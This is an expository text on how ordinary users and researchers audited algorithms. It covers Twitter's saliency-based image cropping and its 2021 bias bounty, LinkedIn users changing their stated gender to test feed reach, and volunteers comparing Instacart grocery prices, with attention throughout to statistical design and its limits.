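*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), written by three Twitter employees, gives the fullest account of the company's cropping software. A model scores every region of a picture. The software then centres a frame of the required shape on the highest-scoring point, and shifts the frame if it would run past the edge of the picture. Faces tend to score highly, but so do objects, text and high-contrast backgrounds. The process does not require identifying anyone's race or gender.

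Only the highest score determines the crop. If two faces score 0.81 and 0.80 and are too far apart to fit in one frame, the preview leaves out the face with 0.80, just as it would if that face had scored 0.20. It leaves out the same face every time anyone posts the picture. Yee and colleagues call this amplification of small differences "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.

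### What the users varied

Madland came across the effect by accident, but many others copied a deliberate test in which a user made a very tall picture with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a long blank space between them. The preview had room for only one face, and it showed McConnell's even when the two men's positions were reversed. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, since Obama's was blue. A user swapped the ties, and both previews still showed McConnell.

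Shen and colleagues reconstructed the episode from the tweets. They found that users went on to vary the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. Li and colleagues quote another user who wanted to darken McConnell's face and lighten Obama's, to check whether a smile or glasses, rather than skin tone, explained the result.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
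| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the positions | The crop favours one end of the picture | Every difference between the two portraits |
| Swap the ties | The crop favours a red tie | Skin, glasses, expression, lighting |
| Change the background or contrast | Skin tone alone decides, if the winner changes | Which other features matter |
| Use cartoons or dogs | The pattern needs a human face, if it appears here too | Whether faces of real people add something |
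| Darken one face and lighten the other | Glasses, expression and face shape, if the winner changes | Whether skin tone matters in itself or through contrast |

Editing the faces would give the best-controlled comparison, for the same reason that Mara and Joel darkened a copy of one portrait. It still would not isolate skin tone completely, because darker skin also contrasts less with dark eyes and more with a pale background.

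A bigger weakness is that all the Obama and McConnell tests used the same two people. If a hundred users upload the same picture, they all get the same crop and learn no more than the first user did. The swaps strongly supported an existence claim, that the software chose this portrait of McConnell over this portrait of Obama wherever each man appeared in the picture. Tests with many different pairs would be needed to support a difference claim about lighter and darker faces.

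One user wrote a script to tweet grids, each showing a Black man, a blank space and a white man, and called it a "systematic experiment". Yee and colleagues cite a user's test of 92 pairs from a research collection of portraits, all on plain white backgrounds. The crop favoured the Black faces. The margin of error for 92 pairs is about 10 percentage points either way, so this is weak evidence that the model preferred darker faces on white backgrounds. But it does make an overwhelming preference for lighter faces unlikely, at least on that background.

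### How many people tested

Most people who took part did not test anything. Li and colleagues found 11,323 tweets about the cropping from 10,160 people, only 5.87% of whom posted more than once. They used a classifier to sort the tweets by what each contributed. The numbers in the last column are the classifier's percentages multiplied by the total.

| What the tweet did | Share of tweets | Approximate number |
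| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69.21% | 7,800 |
| Gave evidence for or against an explanation | 9.68% | 1,100 |
| Put the episode in a social or technical context | 8.09% | 920 |
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.69% | 640 |
| Passed on news, or brought in other people | 4.66% | 530 |

Roughly 1,100 tweets reported a result. Li and colleagues did not separate new tests from copies of someone else's, so the number of people who designed a test must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But they found the tweets by searching for keywords, and a test required only posting a tall picture, so they could easily have missed people who posted one without comment.

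The leading participants were not typical users either. Seven of the ten people who tweeted most had a research or technical background, as did five of the ten whose tweets drew the most likes and retweets. Shen and colleagues add that few participants knew much about this kind of algorithm. One participant still suggested that the software tended to select faces whose features contrasted strongly with bright skin, which is close to the explanation Twitter's researchers later favoured.

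### Twitter's measurement

Twitter responded on 1 October with a blog post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), saying it had tested the model for bias before using it and found none. Its staff had joined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black people, white and Indian people, white and Asian people, and men and women. Twitter conceded that it should have published the test at the time.

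The new study used the same basic design on a larger scale. Yee and colleagues collected photographs of people with Wikipedia pages, along with the gender and ethnic group that Wikidata, a public database, records for each. They kept the photographs of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, placed the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing. An unbiased model would place that point in each group's photographs 50% of the time.

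The first four rows below come from Twitter's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), and the last from the study itself.

| Comparison | Group the model favoured | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
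| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were therefore right about the direction of the bias, which Twitter's first test had missed, probably because the test was too small. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the true figure was 54%, the test had only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Twitter's finding of no bias ruled out little more than a very large bias.

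With 10,000 pairs the margin of error shrinks to about 1 point, but this covers only chance in how the photos were paired. The collection had just 213 white women, so each appeared about 47 times in every comparison that involved white women. A different 213 could have moved the result by more than a point. The people were also mostly Western celebrities, and a label such as "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones. Thong (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, avoided such labels by measuring the lightness and hue of skin separately, and found biases in saliency-based cropping that lightness alone does not capture.

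To investigate why the model behaved as it did, Yee and colleagues also scored each photograph alone and compared the scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white people shrank among women and reversed among men. This suggests that much of the racial gap came from how a face stood out against the rest of the combined picture. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, which contrast more with lighter skin. In the 92 pairs with white backgrounds, the darker faces did better, which fits this explanation.

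Contrast within the face may matter too, because the highest-scoring point was sometimes an eye, and dark eyes stand out more against light skin. In a small extra comparison, the model favoured Asian people over white people in about 60% of pairs. The two groups' skin tones did not differ much, but the Asian people had darker eyes. Yee and colleagues call these explanations speculative and say they would not excuse the disparity. Even with access to the model and its scores, which the users lacked, they could not settle the causal claim.

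### Why the shared examples looked so one-sided

In the most widely shared tests, the crop kept the lighter-skinned face every time, but in Twitter's measurement it did so 54 times in 100. Part of the discrepancy comes from the crop keeping one face and cutting out the other, which makes a tiny difference in score look like a strong preference. The rest may come from which results people chose to post.

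Suppose that 1,000 users each test a different pair of faces, and that the model favours the lighter face in 54% of pairs. Then 540 users see it favour the lighter face and 460 see it favour the darker one. The first group has something alarming to report, while the second may reasonably feel that they have no news. If half of the 540 post their result but only one in twenty of the 460 do, the site will show 270 examples favouring the lighter face and 23 favouring the darker one. The lighter face will be favoured in 92% of the posted examples, even if all of them are real.

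If the model had no preference, each outcome would occur 500 times. With the same posting habits, users would post 250 examples that suggest bias and 25 that don't, so 91% of the posts would suggest bias. A reader could not tell the biased model from the unbiased one by looking at the posts. Retweets would skew the sample further because people share the striking examples.

These posting rates are invented, and it is uncertain how selective the real users were, though some did post counterexamples. Li and colleagues analysed the text of the tweets, not the pictures, so their figures don't measure how often the crop kept the darker face. Either way, testers can easily avoid selective reporting by choosing the pairs before testing them and publishing every result.

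The users' concern was reasonable even though the figure was only 54%. Twitter had around 200 million daily users, and when a popular picture spread, everyone who saw the cropped version saw the same person left out. The 54% does not measure how often this happened, because both the users and the researchers forced a choice between two faces. Many ordinary photographs have one person in them, or several who fit in the frame together. Estimating how often cropping left someone out on Twitter would require a sample of the pictures that people actually posted.

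The choice of pictures can also mislead a careful study. In January 2019, a user noticed that a preview of two women and two men cut off both women's heads and showed their chests, but kept the men's heads. Few other people tested the complaint. Yee and colleagues later checked 100 photographs of each gender, selecting tall ones with more than one high-scoring region, and found that the crop missed the head in at most three per gender. In those, it had usually landed on something like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter reported finding no evidence of objectification.

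In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested the croppers of Twitter, Google and Apple and reached a very different conclusion. They found that body-focused crops on Twitter were worryingly common in full-length photographs of women in front of backdrops covered in logos. The two results are compatible, because text and logos get high scores and a full-length picture leaves plenty of room for the crop to miss the head. The figure of about 3% is fair for Twitter's sample, but it is a poor estimate for people who regularly pose for photographs at events such as film premieres.

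### Twitter drops the crop

In March 2021 Twitter began testing previews that showed photographs with standard proportions in full, and in May it gave them to everyone using its phone apps. Users could also now see the preview before they posted. But in September a spokeswoman told Tech Brew that removing the cropping algorithm was still "a work in progress", and the company had not yet brought uncropped photographs to its website.

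Yee and colleagues argue that adjusting the model until it picked each group half the time would not have been enough. Being the person in the preview is flattering if the tweet is about software engineers and damaging if it is about criminals, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. They also considered picking the crop point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be chosen. This would spread the exclusions around, but the same picture might be cropped differently each time, sometimes around nothing of interest. Twitter concluded that users should choose the crop themselves, which would avoid both problems but take some effort.

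It is hard to say how much of this was due to the users' evidence and how much to their anger. Within two weeks of Madland's tweet, Twitter had committed to reducing automatic cropping. This was long before it measured the bias, and at the time it still maintained that its tests had shown none.

### The 2021 bias bounty

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for problems that its own study had missed. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, wanted to do the same for bias. Twitter (2021) released the model and the code that turned its scores into crops, and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, could enter. Twitter received about 32 entries, most in the last few hours.

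The organisers found it difficult to decide what should win, because people disagree more about what counts as harm than about whether a security flaw lets an intruder in. The scoring rubric covered the type of harm, how much damage it did and how many users it affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Entrants also earned points for explaining why a bias would hurt a community and for covering more than one marginalised group. Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to read and grade everything before four judges, including Twitter's head of security, chose the winners.

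Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize for showing that the model favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* reports that the second-placed team, Halt AI, found that the crop tended to cut out elderly and disabled people. Roya Pakzad, who came third, tested bilingual memes and found that the crop favoured English over Arabic script. Another entrant won a prize for innovation by testing emojis and finding that the model favoured lighter skin tones.

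The first-prize and emoji entries again found a preference for lighter skin, the main complaint in the 2020 tweets. But the bounty did widen the search, since the winning entries also covered age, weight, disability and language, whereas Yee and colleagues had compared people only by race and gender. It was less clearly an audit by ordinary users, because the entrants could run the model themselves and the winners included academic researchers. The submissions were also selective, because an entrant who found no bias had nothing to submit. The judges could examine how each entrant had reached a result, which a reader of a viral tweet usually cannot, but a weekend of grading does not check a result as well as repeating the work would.

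Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the rubric but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Small groups often suffer the worst harms, and Costanza-Chock, who is trans, thought the rule would discourage entrants from looking for problems that affect trans people. The judges and Twitter's team also found the rubric limiting, because several entries they admired had not scored highly enough to win. They created a category of honourable mentions on the spot.

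## LinkedIn users change their stated gender to test the feed

In 2025 many women on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, tried to test whether the feed gave men's posts a wider audience. The feed is the ranked list of posts that each member sees. The women mostly judged by impressions, LinkedIn's count of how often a post has appeared on someone's screen. Anyone who doubted the Twitter tests could upload the same picture and get the same crop, but nobody can repeat a LinkedIn post that exactly, because each time a post goes out, different people are online and different posts compete for their attention.

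### Four people post the same text

Cindy Gallop, a marketing executive turned entrepreneur, saw her LinkedIn impressions collapse in 2025 and was dissatisfied with the company's explanations. That summer she and another entrepreneur, Jane Evans, asked two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, to publish the same post at the same time as them. *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, Rosseinsky's article for The Independent, reports that the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Yet the men's posts did much better. Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, according to *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Telford's article for The Washington Post. Both men got several thousand impressions, and one reached at least as many people as he had followers.

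All four people posted the same text at the same moment, so neither the wording nor a change in LinkedIn's software can explain the gap. But they differed in much more than gender, including their followers, their usual subjects and their histories on the site. With only four posts, the men would have taken the top two places one time in six if the order had been random.

A study of Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking rules, makes it less surprising that a large following didn't help Gallop and Evans. For *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes and found 64,853 sets in which different authors had published exactly the same text within two hours of each other. In 33% of the sets, one copy reached the top 50 while another did not. Authors whom a feed had not shown before did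 worse. Even when they had more followers than the other author, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time. Wang and Singhal did not study gender, and LinkedIn's feed works differently.

### What Megan Cornish changed

Gallop's test inspired Megan Cornish, a social worker turned communications strategist with more than 50,000 followers, whose reach had been falling for months. In November 2025 she announced that her views had shot up after a week as a "man". Her test was a before-and-after comparison without a control, since she had no similar, unchanged account to show what would have happened anyway.

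She also changed several things at once. Briefly's *How Changing 1 Detail Led This Founder to a 400 Percent Boost* quotes her own account on Substack, a newsletter site, which together with Rosseinsky's article gives this list:

- her gender setting, from "woman" to "man"
- her headline, the short description under her name
- her "About" section
- the wording of several older posts, which had done badly the first time

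She used ChatGPT to help make the text more "male-coded", meaning more assertive and more focused on achievements. The rewrite also changed how she described her work. Her About section had opened with her start as a social worker doing therapy in schools, while the new version called her a "strategist who builds and scales ethical mental health brands". A feed that matches posts to readers by profession could reasonably send posts from the two profiles to different audiences, regardless of gender.

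Reports differ on the size of the rise. Telford writes that her impressions "quadrupled", Rosseinsky gives a rise of 399%, and Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'* gives 400%. Upworthy's *Woman changed her gender on LinkedIn as an experiment*, which draws on the Substack post, gives 415%. The last three figures roughly agree, and may come from slightly different dates or measures. But quadrupling is a rise of only 300%, which would take 100 views to 400, while a rise of 400% would take them to 500. Neither Telford nor Rosseinsky gives the number of impressions, so readers can't tell whether a single popular post produced most of the increase.

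Cornish dated the start of her decline by sorting her 46 best posts of the past year by date. This shows when such posts became rarer, but not whether her typical reach also fell, because it leaves out her ordinary posts.

She thought the wording of her posts affected their reach, not just the gender setting. When her write-up of the test got fewer impressions than she had grown used to that week, she attributed this to having written it in her own voice. Many of the women who followed her example credited the gender setting for their results.

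### The wave of imitations

Other women tried their own versions of the test, some with stick-on moustaches in their profile photos. Hinchliffe (2025) collected several results for Fortune in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn*, and Rosseinsky and Telford add others.

| Tester | What she changed | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
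| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Setting, name and photo, for 48 hours | Reach up, even on posts with little engagement | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Removed pronouns, then changed setting | Reposted material went from under 150 impressions to 30,717 | Telford |
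| Cass Cooper | Presented herself as a man | Reach down | Hinchliffe |

Cooper, who is Black, thought her result reflected race as well as gender, because her profile now looked like a Black man's. Telford reports that Cooper also tried presenting herself as a white man, and her reach still fell, though by less. Her explanation is plausible, but a drop in a single account's reach is no better evidence than an increase would be.

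Ayling changed her gender setting in the summer and forgot about it within a day, so she is unlikely to have changed how she wrote, which is an unusual advantage in a test like this. But she had no comparison account, and three months is long enough for a business to attract new readers in other ways. She herself called the test "in no way scientific".

The results range from a decrease to a more than two-hundredfold increase. If the gender setting had a large effect by itself, the tests that changed it should agree more closely. This much variation could still obscure a modest effect.

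### How a rise can happen without any bias

Reach on LinkedIn varies a great deal from week to week. Peter Walker, who writes about start-ups, reported in *You Are Probably Not Being Shadow Banned on LinkedIn* (2025) that his impressions had fallen by more than 60% from one week to the next six times by May of that year. A drop from 10,000 to 4,000 is a fall of 60%, and going back to 10,000 is a rise of 150%. Single posts vary even more. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* describes one post that got 28,873 impressions and another that got 181,026, though the first drew more reactions, comments and reposts. Suppose a woman publishes five posts a week and each normally gets 1,000 impressions. If one of them happens to get 21,000, her weekly total goes from 5,000 to 25,000, a rise of 400%.

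The timing of a test can make this variation look like an improvement. Suppose a woman's weekly impressions are equally likely to be 2,000, 10,000 or 18,000, whatever she does. If she switches to the male setting after a week of 2,000, her next week will average 10,000, again a rise of 400%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: after an unusually bad result, the next one is usually closer to average. It also applies to Cornish's test, since she chose to rewrite old posts that had done badly, and some of those had probably just been unlucky.

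Regression to the mean explains less of her recovery if her reach had been low for months, because bad luck seldom lasts that long. But LinkedIn was changing its feed. The Desk's *LinkedIn rolling back algorithm change* (2025) reports that in July the company was ending a test that had filled some feeds with old posts. In VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*, Tim Jurka, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, describes hundreds of tests over about a year as his team rebuilt the feed. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered a particular person's reach in the week she changed her profile.

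Cornish also changed the wording of her posts, which is a separate problem. Suppose her old posts would get 1,000 impressions each and her rewritten ones 5,000. The table shows two imaginary versions of LinkedIn, one in which only the wording affects impressions and one in which only the gender setting does.

| Setting and wording | Only wording matters | Only setting matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
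| Woman, original wording | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Woman, rewritten | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Man, original wording | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Man, rewritten | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Cornish compared the first row with the last, and those two rows are the same in both versions. She would have needed one of the middle rows to tell the versions apart.

Posts about the trend could also attract more readers than usual. If a woman's four weekly posts usually get 1,000 impressions each, and she adds a fifth about changing her stated gender to male that gets 12,000, her weekly total rises 300%, from 4,000 to 16,000, even though her usual posts did no better than before. This can't explain the rise Cornish first announced, which happened before the announcement, but it could well explain some of the later results.

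Finally, if 1,000 women tried the switch and only 50 saw their impressions triple by chance, those 50 could still post many success stories, much as striking crops drew attention away from dull ones on Twitter. Telford's review of hundreds of posts and comments also found men and women who had seen no meaningful change.

### LinkedIn's replies

LinkedIn published a general explanation of the feed on 11 August 2025, before the November wave of tests, which RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* quotes. Jurka wrote that the ranking system "factors in the author's professional identity", such as experience, skills and the content of the profile. He also said LinkedIn had recently added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to these systems. By LinkedIn's own account, rewriting a profile as Cornish did could affect who sees the author's posts.

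Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, responded to the gender tests on 20 November. Social Media Today quotes her as writing that LinkedIn does not use "demographic information (such as age, race, or gender) as a signal" when it ranks posts and profiles in the feed. She added that LinkedIn's staff had examined some of the users' comparisons and found that distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". She also argued that a side-by-side comparison showing unequal reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias".

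A spokesperson gave journalists a shorter version, which appears in Rosseinsky's article and in an AFP report carried by Mathrubhumi. The spokesperson said that "our algorithms do not use gender as a ranking signal" and that changing gender on a profile "does not affect how your content appears in search or feed". LinkedIn repeated the main point in March 2026, when it described its rebuilt feed.

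### Three meanings of "the algorithm favours men"

The simplest interpretation is that the software reads the gender field and ranks men higher. LinkedIn explicitly denies this, and the users' tests give little reason to doubt the denial. Taylor's 220% rise after changing only the gender setting might count against it, but ordinary variation could also produce a rise like that.

The software could also favour features that correlate with gender without using the gender field. VentureBeat reports that the rebuilt system turns posts, including the author's information and the number of reactions, into text for a language model, and does the same with members' skills and work history. Men and women differ on many of these. *UK businesses could be losing out on diverse talent*, from King's College London, describes research finding that men and women use different words for their work experience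 even at similar levels of seniority. If a model learned that posts about "driving growth" do well, it could give men more reach on average without any data on gender. Malin Frithiofsson, who runs the Swedish firm Daya Ventures, made this argument in a post that AFP quotes. She doubted that LinkedIn had code to promote women less, but thought that bias could arise from the data and from ideas of what a "professional voice" sounds like.

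The third possibility is that readers respond differently to men and women, and the software amplifies the difference. Suppose a feed first shows a post to 100 people, then shows it to 20 new people for every reaction in the previous round. If 5% of readers react, each round reaches another 100 people. If 6% react because the author looks male, each round is a fifth larger than the last, and the tenth round after the first reaches about 620. A slight prejudice among readers can therefore produce a large gap in reach, even though the ranking rule is the same for both authors.

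| Meaning | A change that would test it | Does the reply answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software uses the gender field | The setting alone | Yes, with a denial |
| It uses features that go with gender | Wording or job description, with the setting fixed | Only partly |
| Readers respond differently | A visible name or photo, with the text fixed | Not clearly |

The answers in the second and third rows depend on how broadly we read Jain's statement that gender did not influence distribution. Taken literally, it would exclude all three meanings, because if readers' prejudice affected reach, reach would still depend on gender. But if staff checked only for an effect of the gender field, they would miss the other two. Jain also wrote that LinkedIn tests whether it ranks any group "systematically" lower than another, which bears more directly on the second meaning. To judge those tests,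 an outsider would need to know how many posts they covered and how small a gap they could detect, since Twitter's first bias test found nothing largely because it was too small.

The users' tests often mixed the three meanings. As Social Media Today points out, some testers changed only the gender field in their personal settings and kept their name and photo, so readers' reactions are unlikely to explain those results. Ratcliffe changed all three, so her higher reach could have come from the software, the readers or both.

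### A test that users could run

Ordinary users could test the first meaning fairly well without access to LinkedIn's software. Suppose 200 women sign up on a public list before the test begins. Each takes part for eight weeks, split into four two-week periods. In each period, she sets her gender to "male" for one week and "female" for the other, with a coin toss deciding the order. Her name, photo, pronouns and profile text stay the same throughout.

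She writes all her posts beforehand and uses a second coin toss to decide which batch goes out in which week. Otherwise she might save her best ideas for the weeks when she expects to do well. She publishes the same number of posts each week, at the same times, and doesn't mention the trial until it ends.

The Carta writer found that a post can take off on its fourth day, by which time its author might have changed her setting again. To avoid this, the women could switch settings on Sunday, post on Monday and Tuesday, and record the impressions on Saturday night. Before each week starts, they should also change the field to something else and back, even if the setting is staying the same, in case editing a profile affects reach.

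This design deals with most of the problems in the earlier tests. A woman may still join after her posts have done badly, but their recovery is as likely to fall in a "female" week as in a "male" one. A change in LinkedIn's software would affect women on both settings, because about half of them would be using each at any moment.

For a simple analysis, the group can record which week in each of the 800 pairs got more impressions, leaving out ties. If the setting makes no difference, the "male" week should get more impressions in about 400 pairs, and the number would fall between 372 and 428 in about 95% of such trials. With a fivefold effect of the kind Cornish's followers expected, the "male" week would probably be ahead in so many pairs that the difference would be obvious without statistics. The test could easily miss an effect of a few per cent, so a null result would rule out a large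 effect of the setting but not a small one.

The group would have to publish every pair, including those from women who drop out. Even if the setting had no effect, each woman would have a one in 16 chance of seeing her posts do better in the "male" week all four times. That would happen to about 12 of the 200 women, and any of them could write a persuasive post about it.

To test the second meaning, the women could keep the gender field fixed and toss a coin to decide whether to publish the original or rewritten version of each post. The third meaning is harder to test because the software might also read the name. If a trial varied the visible name and photo, a difference in reach would not show whether readers had caused it. Comparing reactions per impression would help a little, because if the same text drew more under a man's name, readers would be a likely cause. However, the feed might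 also have shown it to a different audience.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of gender on LinkedIn since 2025. Hite (2026), in *Manning up on LinkedIn*, tried changing her profile after reading Telford's article, but a test on one profile has the same weaknesses as the earlier tests. Evans, who took part in the original four-person test, started a petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, asking for transparency and fairness in the feed.

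LinkedIn has the records to answer much of the question and has let outsiders study some of them. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit of 70 million feed ranking events, in which LinkedIn ran the researchers' queries on its own systems and added random noise to the answers to protect individual members. That audit compared industries, but a similar one could compare the reach of men and women who have similar jobs, networks and posting habits. The results would be far better evidence of a difference in reach than any collection of screenshots. Separating the effect of gender from other differences between the two groups would still require an experiment.

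## Volunteers compare Instacart prices at the same moment

On 4 September 2025, volunteers on a video call filled online baskets with the same 20 groceries from the same Safeway supermarket in Seattle. They used Instacart, an American platform for ordering groceries from local stores for pickup or delivery. Some volunteers saw a total of $114.34, and others saw $123.93. They compared their prices during a single call, whereas most of the women who tested LinkedIn had compared one week with another.

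Three organisations ran this test and four others that month: Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank that also campaigns; Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products; and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism group. They wanted to know whether Instacart showed different people different prices for the same item. They had good reason to suspect it did. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers, and it told those retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". The organisers chose the stores and groceries, and the volunteers did the shopping and recorded the prices.

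### What the shared basket controlled for

Volunteers without an Instacart account opened one, and all of them entered the address of the chosen store. Researchers then helped them find 18 to 20 products of a particular brand and size. At the end of the hour, the volunteers took screenshots of the prices, sent them in and filled out a survey about themselves. They stopped before paying, which kept the test free but meant that the results covered only the listed prices, without taxes or service fees.

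Most of these instructions remove an ordinary reason for prices to differ. Shops change their prices over time, but the volunteers shopped at the same moment, so a change would affect all of them. Branches of one chain may charge different prices, so everyone used the same branch. Delivery might also affect prices, so the volunteers chose pickup at the Safeway stores. At the two Target stores, they entered the store's address for delivery, which at least gave everyone the same destination.

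During an hour-long call, volunteers saw five prices for the same dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C.: $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. If the store had raised the price during the call, early and late screenshots would have differed, but one increase would produce only two prices.

The volunteers on the calls lived in different parts of the country, so Instacart could have varied prices by location. To test this, the organisers held the fifth test in a conference room about a mile from another Washington Safeway. Fourteen people there sent in usable results. Groundwork Collaborative describes these as indistinguishable from the results of the video calls. People in the same room still saw different prices, which location can hardly explain, but fourteen people are too few to show that location never matters.

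A few people can detect price differences by comparing prices at the same moment. At the Seattle store, 62% of volunteers saw one price for a box of Wheat Thins crackers, 22% saw a second, and 8% saw each of two others. With those shares, two friends comparing screens would have seen different prices about 55% of the time, and a group of five would have found at least one difference about 91% of the time. The researchers needed many more people to estimate how common each price was and to compare different kinds of shopper.

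### From 437 volunteers to 193 baskets

Across the five tests, 437 people sent in prices, but the researchers used only 193 submissions, or 44%. Some volunteers would not open an account, or had trouble with the shopping or the screenshots. Some could not find a product in the app or browser, and others sent screenshots with items missing. Volunteers also made mistakes, such as choosing the 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one, putting two boxes of pasta in the basket instead of one, or shopping at a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul.

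The researchers were right to reject the mistakes, because a bigger box of Cheerios costs more and would look like a different price for the same item. The incomplete baskets are a harder case. Their totals can't be compared, but Groundwork Collaborative reports that almost every submission contained some relevant data, and the researchers could have used those prices to compare single items. Keeping only complete baskets made the data set cleaner but much smaller. An organiser who checked each person's basket before the call ended could probably have saved many of the rejected baskets.

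The losses probably did little harm to the main finding, since trouble with screenshots has no obvious connection to the price Instacart shows for eggs. They matter more for comparisons between kinds of shopper, because people who didn't finish may have been older, or newer to Instacart, than those who did. They also make 437 a misleading measure of the study's size. The analysis covers 193 people divided among five tests, and the Seattle test had 39, according to Money Digest's *Consumer Reports Investigation Says Instacart Might Be Charging You More*.

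### How much the prices differed

The researchers found more than one price for 74% of the items. The five tests covered 96 items, counting the same product at different stores separately, so 74% is probably 71 items. For the items that varied in price, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest gap was 23%. Safeway's own corn flakes, for example, cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69 at one of the Washington stores. Money Digest lists Heinz ketchup and Barilla pasta among the products that had a single price in Seattle.

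Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because every basket included items with only one price. A shopper with a cheap basket could also see high prices for particular items. One person had the lowest total but the highest price for both peanut butter and carrots.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total reported | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
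| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The totals come from Groundwork Collaborative, and the percentages are calculated from them. The five gaps average 6.3%, less than the reported 7%. Leaving out either Washington store raises the average to 6.7%, which rounds to 7%, so the researchers may have excluded the small conference-room test, but that is a guess.

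Some shoppers saw the same final price with a different discount. Everyone at the Seattle store could buy Premium saltines for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. The same box appeared to be 33% off for some people and 40% off for others. Money Digest writes that this violates federal rules on deceptive pricing. Consumer Reports (2025) was more careful in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It conceded that the store might technically have charged all three original prices for a reasonable time, and asked the agency to investigate.

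### Price groups and the evidence that prices differed

The shoppers at each store fell into what the researchers call "distinct price groups", and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. In Saint Paul, 97% of shoppers belonged to one of seven groups. About a quarter were in the cheapest group and 5% were in the most expensive. ClickOrlando's *AI assisted experiments on Instacart may be raising your grocery bill* (2025) reported that no two people saw an identical set of prices, which contradicts this finding.

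The groups are also good evidence that the differences were real. If volunteers had picked the wrong sizes or misread their screens, their totals would have been scattered. Several people are very unlikely to make the same errors and end up with identical prices on about 20 products.

If 15 items in a basket each had two possible prices, and Instacart's software chose between them separately for every item and shopper, there would be 32,768 possible combinations of prices. Two of the 39 shoppers would almost never get the same one. Many shoppers did match, so the software must have assigned sets of prices to groups of shoppers. Instacart says it randomly assigned customers to groups by product category and store, which could produce this pattern. But a system that sorted shoppers into a few types by their personal data could also produce it.

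The evidence is therefore very strong that Instacart showed different people different prices for the same item, at the same store, at practically the same time. Instacart also confirmed it, whereas LinkedIn's users never got a comparable admission. The company told the researchers that 10 retail partners were running price tests, though it said that most customers saw the standard price. Instacart had no business relationship with Target, but it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and was testing how large that charge should be.

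The 74% is a frequency claim about only the chosen products at five stores on particular days in September, so it does not mean that three-quarters of everything on Instacart had several prices. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at each of 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. This extends the existence claim to more chains, but two products per retailer give little evidence of how common the practice was at any of them.

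### Did Instacart use personal data?

Many people who read about the study feared personalised pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to set their price. The researchers looked for signs of this by comparing average prices between groups of shoppers defined by age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart. They then ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The differences were small and could easily have arisen by chance.

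Random assignment would produce this result, but so would personalisation based on something the survey did not cover, such as the shopper's device or what they had looked at in the app. The researchers also did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, so their analysis of past Instacart use covers only the two Target stores.

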